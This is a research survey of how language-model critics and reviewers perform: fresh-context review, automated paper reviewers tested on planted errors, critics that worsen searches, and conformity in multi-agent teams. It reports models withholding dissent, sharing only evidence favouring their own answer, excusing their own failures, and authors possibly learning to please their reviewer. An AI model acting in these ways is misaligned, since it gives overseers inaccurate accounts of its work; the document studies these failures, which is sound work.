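No published experiment seems to have tested the same reviewer with and without an instruction to attack, both in the author's session and in a fresh one. The closest evidence suggests that a harsher instruction is a poor substitute for separating the reviewer from the author. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reconsidering the same first answers to reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

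In the results on code patches, models were worse at ranking good patches above bad ones when they rated a patch in the session that produced it. This suggests that an instruction to attack can replace a fresh context only if it restores that ability, not if it just makes the model more willing to object.

Wording can sometimes make a model use knowledge it otherwise would not. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after an error in a model's reply, the average blind spot shrank by 89 percent. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B rose from 12 to 87 percent correct, about what it scored with the mode on. But "Wait" prompts a second look without claiming there is a flaw. Every test item also contained an error, so the result does not show how many correct answers the word would lead models to abandon.

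A separate reviewer can help without being told to attack the work. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, and Song asked the reviewer to check five things, including factual accuracy and completeness. Neither told the reviewer to assume the work was flawed. The benefit of a fresh context was clear for rating patches and uncertain for finding planted errors. A fresh context requires only one extra session, so it is a sensible first change. Whether to then add an instruction to attack depends on which errors the fresh reviewer makes. Tanveer's Gemini reviewer already rejected a third of its own correct answers, so a lower threshold for rejection would probably have made it worse.

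## Critics inside automated research systems

An automated research system uses language models to choose a question, run experiments and write up the results. Its critic has a harder job than a code reviewer, because running a test settles few of a paper's claims. A paper can also be well written and still wrong. In recent tests, reviewers found between about 2 and 81 percent of the errors that researchers planted in papers. Few of those tests measured how often the reviewers objected to things that were right.

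### Why papers are hard to check

Some claims in a paper can't be checked from the paper alone. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) gives an example from a review by its own agent. The paper under review claimed that its method could reconstruct a scene in under ten seconds. The agent searched for the hardware behind this figure, found only the processors used for training, and marked the claim "invalid" in its notes. The claim could still be true, but someone would have to run the method to find out.

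Papers often leave out details needed to reproduce their experiments. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4 percent. Even with complete instructions, repeating an experiment can take days of computing, and a scaled-down run may show only whether the effect is in the reported direction. Repeating an experiment also can't show whether the idea behind it is new or important.

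A reviewer that sees only the manuscript also can't tell whether the code did what the text describes, which matters for papers written by language models. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) list incorrect implementations of the main idea, weak methods and inaccurate citations among the common faults of papers from their own system.

Researchers evaluate automated paper reviewers in two main ways. One is to compare a reviewer's verdicts with a conference's decisions, but those decisions are unreliable. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, two committees independently judged the same submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The other way is to plant errors in papers and check whether the reviewer finds them. This gives a definite right answer, but only for the kinds of error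 that somebody thought to plant.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

Yamada and colleagues' system, The AI Scientist, produces complete machine-learning papers, starting from a code template that people supply or writing its own code from scratch. Its reviewer reads the finished paper and follows the NeurIPS review guidelines to score its soundness, presentation and contribution, list its strengths and weaknesses, and recommend acceptance or rejection. The model writes five such reviews and then, in the role of an area chair (the person who decides on a paper after reading its reviews), gives a final verdict. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes the first version, in which GPT-4o did the reviewing and went through five rounds of self-reflection.

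Under these instructions, the reviewer has to look for strengths as well as weaknesses. The review is also the last step, so it cannot improve the paper. The researchers use the verdicts mainly to compare versions of the system.

Yamada and colleagues treat "accept" as the positive verdict, so a false positive in their paper is a bad paper that the reviewer accepted. If papers rejected by a conference count as defective, the published error rates convert as follows. The last two columns use the usual formulas for sensitivity and threshold.

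| Reviewer | Recall (rejected papers it also rejects) | False-alarm rate (accepted papers it rejects) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 83% | 52% | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2024 version, papers from 2022 | 69% | 39% | 0.78 | −0.11 |
| 2026 version, papers from 2017–2024 | 55% | 17% | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| 2026 version, papers from 2025 | 48% | 17% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The papers from 2025 are the fairest test, because the model could not have seen them in training. On those papers, the automated reviewer was about as good as the human committee at telling good papers from bad, but it was more lenient. It accepted about half of the bad papers, while the committee rejected about half of the good ones. At these rates, it would accept 66 percent of the papers in a test set where the conference had accepted 44 percent. The comparison is rough because the papers came from different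 conferences, and because NeurIPS accepted only about a quarter of its submissions, which forced its committees to be strict.

The acceptance threshold depends heavily on the reviewing model. *GUIDE* (2025), a paper about systems that advise researchers on their ideas, ran The AI Scientist's review agent with three other models. The agent accepted 17.1 percent of papers with GPT-4.1-nano, 69.2 percent with QwQ-32B and 85.4 percent with DeepSeek-R1, while the true acceptance rate was 31.7 percent. None of the three models was right more than 61.2 percent of the time, which is less than the 68.3 percent accuracy of rejecting every paper.

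Yamada and colleagues found that the automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers by newer models, and concluded that the system improves as models do. They may be right, but the same trend would appear if newer models had only become better at writing papers that a language model rates highly.

Human reviewers provided a more independent check. The researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop that accepted 70 percent of submissions, and told its reviewers that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three scored an average of 6.33, above the workshop's threshold. The researchers judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. People had picked the most promising work at each stage, so the result does not show that the automated reviewer can identify good papers.

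### Google's co-scientist and co-mathematician

Google's Co-Scientist uses critics earlier, before anyone has run an experiment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes agents that propose hypotheses and research plans for scientists. A Reflection agent reviews the proposals. A Ranking agent then compares them in a tournament and gives each an Elo rating, a score also used in chess. A new hypothesis starts at 1200, gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it loses. On the usual Elo scale, a hypothesis rated 400 points above another should win about ten comparisons for each one it loses.

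The ratings determine which hypotheses receive more of the scientists' time and the system's computing power. An Evolution agent keeps refining the hypotheses. The Reflection agent also looks for recurring problems in the tournament results and adjusts its later reviews. Scientists can add their own reviews.

A tournament can only rank the hypotheses against each other, so one will come first even if all of them are false. Feeding the results back into the reviews could also spread a mistake. If the Ranking agent ranked one type of explanation too highly, the Reflection agent might start to treat the lack of that type of explanation as a recurring fault.

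To isolate the critic's contribution, researchers would have to run the system with and without the Reflection agent's reviews and ask scientists to judge both sets of hypotheses without knowing which was which. Higher Elo ratings would not be enough, because the system assigns them itself.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a mathematician works alongside agents that search the literature, run computations and try to prove theorems. In early tests, the system helped researchers solve open problems and find references they had overlooked. It also scored 48 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which was a record at the time. That score is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much reviewer agents contributed. Benchmark problems also have known answers, whereas in open-ended research the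 mathematician has to judge whether an argument is sound and worth pursuing.

In other systems, the author's next step depends on the review. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an agent revises a paper up to five times, and each new version receives a fresh review. A comparison group of papers goes through the same rounds, but the agent receives only a fixed instruction to review its own work. This helps separate the value of the reviews from the value of extra attempts. However, the reviewer also scores every version, so an author that learned to please it would appear to improve. The paper warns that a stronger author does not make such a loop reliable if the reviewer keeps rewarding the wrong changes. It therefore compares the reviewer's scores with those of human reviewers before using them to measure progress.

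### How many planted errors reviewers find

ProReviewer, the agent that marked the ten-second claim invalid, reads a paper one section at a time and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes. It can change a claim's status as it reads, and every strength or weakness in its final review must cite log entries. Fang and colleagues tested it on 115 papers in which other researchers had altered a finding, a result or a conclusion. A reviewer got credit only if it mentioned the error among the paper's weaknesses.

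ProReviewer found 27 percent of the errors. The reviewer from the second version of The AI Scientist found 21 percent, although it ran on a model about fifty times larger. Two reviewers trained on human reviews found 2 and 5 percent.

Reviews that scored higher for quality did not always catch more errors. TreeReview, a system that breaks a review into a branching set of questions, scored 0.55 out of 1 for quality, while The AI Scientist's reviewer scored 0.45 using the same large model. But TreeReview found 19 percent of the planted errors, slightly fewer than the 21 percent found by The AI Scientist's reviewer.

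When ProReviewer missed an altered result, about half the time it had not compared the number with the relevant table or figure. Reversed causes were especially difficult, and 12 of the missed findings in a sample of 50 involved one. If a paper originally found that A causes B, the altered version might state that B causes A. That can sound just as plausible, so a reviewer has to think about the design of the experiment to notice the problem.

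In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and confirmed that a reader could detect each one from other evidence in the manuscript. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1 percent of the errors with an ordinary prompt. Telling them to cross-check the paper, for example by comparing numbers in the abstract with the tables, raised this to 22.2 percent.

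With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls as a model gets deeper when the tables show it rising. Giving the models the paper's figures led them to find fewer errors and give higher scores. These are older models, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the best current reviewers can find.

Newer models can do much better. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) inserted false claims, faulty reasoning, mathematical errors and experimental design flaws into papers from eight fields. It compared a single prompt with OpenAIReview, a system that checks each passage against the neighbouring text and a running summary of the paper. The summary lets the model detect, for instance, that a symbol has changed meaning since an earlier section.

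| Model | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% |

All six models found more errors with OpenAIReview, and much of the gain came from catching errors in prose. In one comparison, the reviewer caught 68.4 percent of the faulty reasoning, up from 36.8 percent.

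Another system, 'coarse, gives each section to a separate agent, adversarially checks proofs in mathematical sections, and then filters the comments. With each of the four cheaper models, it found fewer errors than the single prompt. The adversarial check may not be the cause, because the final filter could have removed valid comments.

Nguyen and colleagues also pooled the errors that each of the six models found with OpenAIReview, which raised recall to 83.3 percent. Pooling can only raise recall, so a team would need to know how many false comments the five extra reviewers added.

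*Auditing AI peer reviewers* supports the idea that the choice of model matters most. Its benchmark has 357 planted errors in 30 papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors when given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. A 978-line prompt with instructions for checking citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems raised Gemini's share to 37.3 percent and Claude's to 53.3 percent, but barely changed GPT-5.5's. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 81.1 percent, the highest share of any reviewer.

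Tools helped with errors that a reviewer could check mechanically. With the long prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers without tools, and 91.1 percent when it could write and run programs. Misquoted sources were harder to detect. Skepthical, a system that always retrieves and reads the cited papers, found 46.7 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer found more than 26.7 percent. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature.

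### False alarms on unaltered papers

A paper without planted errors may still contain its authors' mistakes, so researchers can't count every objection to it as false, as they can with a program they know to be correct. Someone has to judge each objection separately.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* checks the reviewers' objections using model panels, retrieved sources, algebra software and short programs. For most reviewers, fewer than 10 percent of the objections to unaltered papers were clearly false. Objections about mathematics were the main source of error.

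This is a share of objections, so it does not give the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound papers that a reviewer would flag. With the one-sentence prompt, for example, GPT-5.5 raised 12 clearly false objections to the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, or 0.8 per paper. The researchers did not count tentative objections or matters of interpretation, which an author would still have to read and answer.

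Nguyen and colleagues compared stronger papers, which had many citations, awards or high review scores, with weaker ones, most of which conferences had rejected. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made an average of 22.2 comments on the weaker papers and 15.8 on the stronger ones. In a pair with one paper of each kind, the weaker paper received more comments 83 percent of the time. The number of comments is therefore some guide to quality, but a team that rejected papers for receiving any comment would reject almost every paper.

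Grok-4.1-Fast's shorter lists of comments were nearly as useful for telling weaker papers from stronger ones. It averaged 6.8 comments on weaker papers and 2.2 on stronger ones, and it gave the weaker paper in a pair more comments 80 percent of the time. But it found far fewer of the planted errors than GPT-5.5.

When Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public, users gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike. Users complained most often about false positives and nitpicks. Votes are only weak evidence of precision, because an author may dislike a valid criticism and only some users vote.

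Alharbi used the cross-checking instruction only on manuscripts with planted errors, so its effect on false alarms is unknown.

Fang and colleagues had people check 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews against the papers. For 84.2 percent of the points, the log entries described the paper accurately and supported the point. The most common mistakes were numbers from the wrong row or column of a table and explanations that the paper never gave. The sample included praise as well as criticism, so this check does not give a false-alarm rate.

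### Errors that a reviewer notices but does not act on

A reviewer can notice an error and still leave it out of the review. In a sample of altered conclusions that ProReviewer seemed to have missed, it had recorded the problem in its log 44 percent of the time but raised other weaknesses in the final review instead. In one case, it noted in the log that a conclusion was stronger than the results justified, but criticised only missing comparisons and too few ablations in the review.

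Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between an auditor's findings and its scores. They propose that researchers publish a structured package containing their claims, code, results and a record of what they tried, including failed approaches. An agent called the Rigor Auditor reads the package without running the code. It lists problems by severity and gives six scores from 1 to 5, using written definitions of each score.

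To test the auditor, Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of defect in each of 23 packages.

| Planted defect | Packages in which the auditor found it |
|---|---|
| A claim that cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim much broader than its evidence | 23 of 23 |
| A claim that recommends an approach recorded as a failure | 23 of 23 |
| A claim with no statement of what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
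| An experiment linked to a claim that does not exist | 5 of 23 |

The researchers call the third kind a leak because a rejected idea reappears in the claims. The auditor labelled 22 of the 23 leaks "critical". One of its six scores measures whether the claims agree with the record of what the researchers tried. The scoring guide calls for a 1 if the two contradict each other and a 2 if the record is boilerplate, but the auditor gave a 3 or a 4 in all 22 cases.

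A system that read only the scores could therefore pass a package in which the auditor had found a critical contradiction. Liu and colleagues recommend calculating the scores from the list of findings instead of asking the agent for them separately. A rule could cap the relevant score at 2 whenever the list contains a critical finding. But a mistaken "critical" label would then lower the score automatically. The test does not show how often that would happen, because every package contained planted defects.

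The auditor did worst on experiments that no claim mentioned. It usually overlooked them because it started from the claims and looked for the experiments behind them. The remedy here is even simpler, since the system already includes an ordinary program that checks whether every claim number named by an experiment exists. The packages had passed this check before the researchers added the defects, and running it again afterward would have caught all 23.

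Scores can also be uninformative from the start. Human reviewers gave Alharbi's three groups of papers average scores of 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. Reading the text alone, the two models gave all three groups between 7.0 and 7.2. When Alharbi had a model act as editor and read the reviews along with the manuscript, it made the same decision as the conference 60.6 percent of the time. A rule that accepted every paper with an average score of at least 6 did equally well.

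### When a critic makes a search worse

A critic can also do harm by steering the next experiment. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Critic Can Hurt*, using automated machine learning, where a program tries different ways of building a predictive model and keeps the best one. Each search could try 8 of 96 possible configurations. After each attempt, a language model commented on the results so far and named the next configuration to try. The researchers compared this with picking configurations at random.

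They measured the final model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. With Llama 3.1 8B as critic, the search did worse than random on seven of eight datasets. A typical loss was about 0.03, but on one dataset the score fell from 0.93 to 0.68.

The search always keeps its best result, so bad advice cannot damage what it has already found, but it can use up the remaining attempts. Du and colleagues tested this by corrupting the choices of a reliable search method. Random mistakes did almost no harm because they amounted to ordinary exploration, while mistakes that consistently pointed towards poor configurations did much more.

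They derive a condition that a critic must meet to be useful in a simplified model of the search:

q × (m − 1) > β

Here *q* is the share of rounds in which the critic gives good advice, *m* is the number of random attempts that one piece of good advice is worth, and *β* is the share of rounds in which the critic misleads the search. A misleading round is worth nothing, and a round with neither good nor misleading advice is worth one random attempt. Suppose good advice is worth three random attempts and the critic gives it in 20 percent of rounds. Compared with random choice, good advice then gains 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 attempts per round. If the critic also misleads the search in half of the rounds, it loses 0.5 attempts per round, and random choice would be better. Du and colleagues warn that a real critic may not help even if it meets the condition.

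Stronger critics usually did less harm, though a large model could still do harm. On six datasets, Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed the AUC by more than 0.006, while Llama 3.3 70B did worse than random on five. The harm from the 8B critic nearly disappeared on the three datasets where the researchers allowed 20 attempts and offered 250 configurations. They changed both numbers together, so it is unclear which mattered.

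Random search already came so close to the best available configuration that even an ideal critic could have gained only about 0.005. Good advice might help much more in a harder search. The researchers also used one model call for both the comment and the choice of configuration, so the model may have analysed the results well and then chosen badly. The experiment still shows why a team should compare a search that uses a critic with an otherwise identical search without one, since a search may keep improving but do so more slowly than random choice would.

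### The verdict of the original authors

Planted errors test whether a reviewer notices local mistakes, but a paper without such mistakes can still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors, who knew the questions well, then graded what the agents produced.

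The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results.

Review by the original authors is a more demanding test than the workshop review of The AI Scientist's papers. A workshop reviewer has limited time and sees only the paper, while the original authors have spent months on the question and know which approaches work. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method partly because they consider blind peer review overstretched and inconsistent. But the original authors are not neutral and might undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work.

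The experiment does not show whether an automated critic would have reached the same verdict. Someone could test this by giving several automated reviewers the two results and the human papers on the same questions, then checking whether the reviewers preferred the human work for the reasons the authors gave.

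## Which findings about people hold for language models

Researchers explain much of people's behaviour in groups by motives such as fear, loyalty and resentment. A language model may behave the same way without the motive, or may never be in a situation where the motive matters. A finding about people is therefore only a guess about models until someone tests it on them.

### Fear of social cost

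Irving Janis wanted groups to appoint a devil's advocate because members who disagree often keep quiet to avoid looking disloyal. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested whether models keep quiet too. Teams of agents discussed questions over several rounds. In each round, every agent posted an answer to the team and also answered the same question privately, having been told that nobody would see that reply. The researchers counted an agent as withholding dissent if it had privately disagreed with the majority and then posted the majority's answer.

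Agents withheld more when their instructions told them to value cohesion, and less when the instructions told them to answer honestly. Discussion can correct a mistaken majority only if the few agents with the right answer win others over faster than they give in. In the researchers' mathematical model, this requires:

(1 − c) × γ > c × a

Here *c* is how often agents who could dissent post the majority's answer instead, and *a* is the share of those cases in which they also adopt it privately. *γ* is how much more often agents who see dissent move to the right answer than away from it. If *γ* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.6, a correct minority grows only if agents withhold dissent less than 25 percent of the time. If *a* falls to 0.2, the limit rises to 50 percent.

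This measure of withholding also counts agents that the majority has persuaded. To test whether withholding itself did harm, Mansuri and colleagues controlled it directly in four models. When every agent had to post the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion nearly disappeared. When no agent could withhold, the benefit rose only for GPT-4o mini, whose public and private answers had differed. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, had given the same answers in private as in public. Their conformity looks more like persuasion than withholding, so inviting them to speak freely would reveal few hidden objections.

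Discussion helped more with a model's reasoning mode switched off, because agents then privately adopted the majority's answer less often. However, the agents could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so they never had to answer a full argument. The link between withholding and the benefit of discussion was also unclear on one of the three outside benchmarks.

### Arguing without believing

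People who play devil's advocate can struggle to argue for something they don't believe, and may make only superficial objections. Models can also fail to argue an assigned side, but this seems to happen more when they defend a statement than when they criticise it. *When Roles Fail* (2026) gave models factual information about political statements and had them act as charitable or critical advocates. A single contradicting fact was enough to make models fail in the charitable role. Claude Sonnet tended to switch sides, while Mistral Large tended to drop the role. Supporting facts undermined the critical role less, and the critic's compliance was 78 percent even in an unfavourable case.

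Models also differ in how often they argue against a correct answer when told to. In Abbasloo's tests, o3 nearly always did, and GPT-5-nano seldom did.

Being more willing to criticize does not necessarily make a reviewer better. A person who runs out of honest objections may argue weakly, and listeners can take that as a sign that the plan is sound. Listeners lose that sign when a model keeps raising spurious objections to work that the facts support.

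### Whether a model discounts a staged objection

Nemeth and colleagues found that an assigned dissenter stimulated people less than a sincere one, even with the same script. For an assigned critic to have the same handicap with a model author, four things have to be true:

1. People respond less to an objection when they know that someone assigned the critic to make it.
2. This knowledge, and not a weaker argument, causes the difference.
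3. The model author knows about the assignment.
4. A model author that knows about it gives the objection less weight.

The experiments on people support the first two premises, because the identical scripts rule out a difference in the arguments. The third premise is often false, because the instruction to attack is in the reviewer's prompt and the author usually receives only the reviewer's comments, though their tone may reveal the role. It is unknown whether the fourth premise is true.

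The handicap disappears if the author doesn't know about the assignment or ignores it, and shrinks if the author knows but discounts the objection only a little. It could even become an advantage if the author treats a title such as "adversarial reviewer" as a sign of authority and gives in more readily than it would to an ordinary comment.

Related experiments have had mixed results. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a piece of work had little effect. But Chen and colleagues' auditors were quicker to reject a recommendation when it came with a detailed account of how it had been checked. A description of how a message was produced can therefore change how a model responds to it.

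Experiments on debate between models often don't tell the other models that one of them has been assigned its position. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), one agent is told to defend a claim whatever the others reply, and the honest participants' instructions don't mention this. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), a challenger is privately told to oppose the previous speaker's conclusion and not to mention the order. Abbasloo's prompts also hid the order. This secrecy lets researchers study the effect of disagreement, but not the effect of knowing that it was staged.

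No published experiment seems to have tested how a model responds when told that its critic was assigned to disagree. Researchers could adapt Nemeth's design by giving a model identical objections to its work, half of them valid, and varying how they describe the critic. They would tell the model either that the critic came to the objection unprompted, that it was assigned to object, or that it was assigned to object but also agreed with the objection. A control group would receive no description.

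The result could matter in practice because models, unlike Nemeth's listeners, tend to give in to criticism too easily. An author model that discounted staged objections might keep more of its correct work, provided it still accepted the valid ones.

### Resentment after conflict

Human groups that argue over a plan tend to make better decisions but accept them less readily, and a devil's advocate can cause personal friction. A hostile comment cannot affect a model's later sessions if no record of the session is kept, but it stays in the context of the current session and could affect later replies there.

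*Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) compared how people and models respond to attacks on their character. People responded with a character attack of their own in 32 percent of cases, and models in 15 to 17 percent. Models gave a logical rebuttal in 67 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent for people. When models attacked back, they often used aggressive or toxic language. Some models behaved more like people when given a speaker's personality.

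These are immediate replies, so they don't show whether a model would later cooperate less with its critic or carry out an agreed plan less carefully. An agent with lasting memory might also read a record of the earlier dispute, so its later behaviour would need a separate test.

### Unshared information

Human groups often discuss what everyone knows and overlook facts that only one member has. Language models can make the same mistake. In Mansuri and colleagues' main task, the agents could find the right answer only by combining their private clues. Reasoning models tended to share evidence that supported their own choice and withhold evidence for the correct answer.

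A team almost never succeeded without enough shared evidence, so its accuracy was roughly:

accuracy = share of rounds with enough evidence × share of those in which the team answers correctly

In teams of language models, Mansuri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini used shared evidence less well than the reasoning models but shared more of the decisive clues and gained more from discussion. A hypothetical example shows how sharing more can outweigh using evidence less well. If a team shares enough evidence 40 percent of the time and then answers correctly 90 percent of the time, its accuracy is 36 percent. A team that shares enough 70 percent of the time but then answers correctly only 60 percent of the time reaches 42 percent.

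Agents were also more willing to disagree when a clue gave them a strong reason. They withheld least on a benchmark where each private clue ruled out one option, and most on medical cases where the private clues were mostly neutral.

This finding applies only if the agents have different information. If two copies of a model read the same files, neither has facts the other lacks, however strongly one criticizes the other. A team could give the reviewer material the author lacks, such as the bug history, and require it to report evidence on both sides.

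### The Catfish agent

Even agents that start with different answers may settle on one without discussing it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied this "silent agreement" in teams of models that answer medical questions (*Silence is Not Consensus*). Two existing systems agreed silently 61 to 89 percent of the time on hard questions from two collections.

Silent agreement was not always a sign of error. In a system called MedAgents, the agents agreed silently on 64.0 percent of all MedQA questions and 61.9 percent of those they got wrong. In another system, MDAgents, silent agreement was somewhat more common on the questions answered wrongly, at 68.1 percent compared with 61.0 percent overall. Breaking the silence might therefore fail to improve an answer, or might change a correct answer to a wrong one.

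Wang and colleagues added a dissenting "Catfish" agent, named after the belief that a catfish in a tank keeps sardines active. What it does depends on how difficult a moderator considers the case:

- For a basic case, it checks the moderator's own diagnosis and comments only if it finds a meaningful problem.
- For an intermediate case, it joins a group of experts in an assigned speciality and watches for weak reasoning or early agreement.
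- For an advanced case, it moves between several teams and chooses its own speciality.

The Catfish also adjusts its tone, starting with gentle prompts, asking sharper questions if the evidence is thin, and openly challenging the group if everyone agrees quickly. In intermediate cases, the discussion ends if two of the Catfish's consecutive interventions fail to produce real disagreement.

The researchers tested parts of the design on MedQA, using GPT-4o for the agents.

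| Version | Correct answers | Silent agreement in intermediate cases |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Catfish advises the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| Catfish joins the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
| Both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The drop in silence is too large to be due to chance, but one would expect a drop after adding an agent whose job is to speak up. The rise in accuracy is smaller but is better evidence that dissent helped. If the test had about 100 questions, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the 14-point gain is only just large enough to rule out chance, and the five-point gain from adjusting the tone could be due to chance.

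Without a Catfish, the agents got nearly two-thirds of these questions wrong, so they had few correct answers that a Catfish could have led them to change. On another set, where Wang and colleagues say most questions needed little reasoning, the full system scored 28.8 percent with GPT-4o, while two other methods scored 37.0 and 38.4 percent.

### Explaining a failure as actor and as reviewer

People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on those people. Psychologists call this actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for it in six models. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures with no clear cause, such as a timeout that could have come from a slow server or a badly chosen setting. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had acted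 and once as an outside auditor, and had to blame either the agent or something outside it.

Half the records, 100 in all, described two agents working together. On these, DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the human pattern 31 times, excusing the agent when given the role of actor and blaming it when given the role of auditor. It did the opposite 8 times. The other models showed the human pattern 23 to 29 times and the opposite 3 to 10 times. Random variation would have gone in both directions about equally, so the role must have affected the judgement.

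On the other 100 records, which described failures between a person and an agent, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict only 6 times. It blamed the agent in both roles on the remaining 94, so it was consistent mainly because it gave the same answer for almost every record.

These failures had no known cause, so the test could not show which role judged better. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, in which a model had to answer questions from retrieved documents or database tables. A failure had an external cause if the necessary evidence was missing, and came from the model's reasoning if the evidence was there but the answer was wrong.

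ReTAS is a small model trained to state the explanation typical of its role, use the evidence to challenge it, and then reconcile the two. On financial questions, ReTAS gave the right diagnosis 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 43 to 55 percent for three larger models that were only prompted. Its diagnosis changed with its role in 12.4 percent of cases, compared with 18 to 53 percent for the others. ReTAS had been trained on the same kind of task, which may explain part of its lead. The prompts also told the other models to act as a "defensive" executor or a "critical" observer, so some of their inconsistency may come from following those instructions.

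Without training, prompting a model to take both views made little difference on the financial questions. The share of correct diagnoses rose by 1.8 percentage points for QwQ-32B and 3.1 for Qwen3-30B, and fell by 0.6 for GLM-4.6. Li and colleagues also report that agents told to "be objective" typically kept defending themselves.

An author and a reviewer can disagree about the cause of a failure because of their roles, even if they are the same model with the same evidence. For example, if a program times out, asking the reviewer to be harsher makes the reviewer more likely to blame the code, but checking the server's log could show what happened.

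### Models as devil's advocates for people

People who play devil's advocate can lose their colleagues' goodwill, so a language model might be a safer choice. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues added a model as devil's advocate to groups making risk predictions. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, the model could improve decisions under the right conditions, because groups examined the information more carefully.

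*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in 12 groups of four people. In each group, three "seniors" could decide whether the fourth member, a "junior", received a bonus. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. Each group made one decision without the AI and another with GPT-4o, which posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

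On seven-point scales, satisfaction with the process rose significantly from 5.10 to 5.55, and satisfaction with the outcome rose significantly from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished, rose from 5.38 to 5.65, which could be due to chance. One junior said the AI made them feel less alone in disagreeing. One senior found it useful as a trigger at first but increasingly ignored it. The tasks had no correct answer, so the study does not show whether the decisions improved.

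*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes another system, in which a junior member can send an objection privately to the AI. The AI rephrases it and posts it as its own, mixed with counterarguments it generates itself, so the others can't tell that a colleague disagrees.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested both systems with 96 people in 24 groups. Every group first made one decision without AI. Half the groups then used the AI that only generated counterarguments, and half used the version with the private channel, which only the junior member knew about. The counterargument-only AI improved the atmosphere and satisfaction. The counterargument-only half of the study had the same design and number of people as the 2025 experiment, so the two results may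 not be independent.

The private channel made juniors participate more, but it lowered their psychological safety and satisfaction. The researchers had expected it to make them feel safer. One possible explanation is that hiding the source protected the junior but also hid that a real colleague believed the objection, which made dissent effective in Nemeth's experiments. Across the study, groups chose the option that seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time.

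In the 2026 design study, 45 design students proposed changes to a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After writing a first draft, 15 students reviewed their own work, 15 followed written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the site's users, and 15 received objections that GPT-4.1 wrote on behalf of those users. The third group knew that an AI had written the objections.

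| Measure | Own review | Written instructions | AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (out of 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (out of 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students with the AI critic edited more ideas than those who reviewed their own work, and reported reconsidering more. But students given written instructions edited almost as many ideas and reported reconsidering just as much. Much of the benefit therefore came from thinking about conflicts and did not require an opponent. The students also didn't know whether real users would share the objections, and no outside judge rated whether the designs improved.

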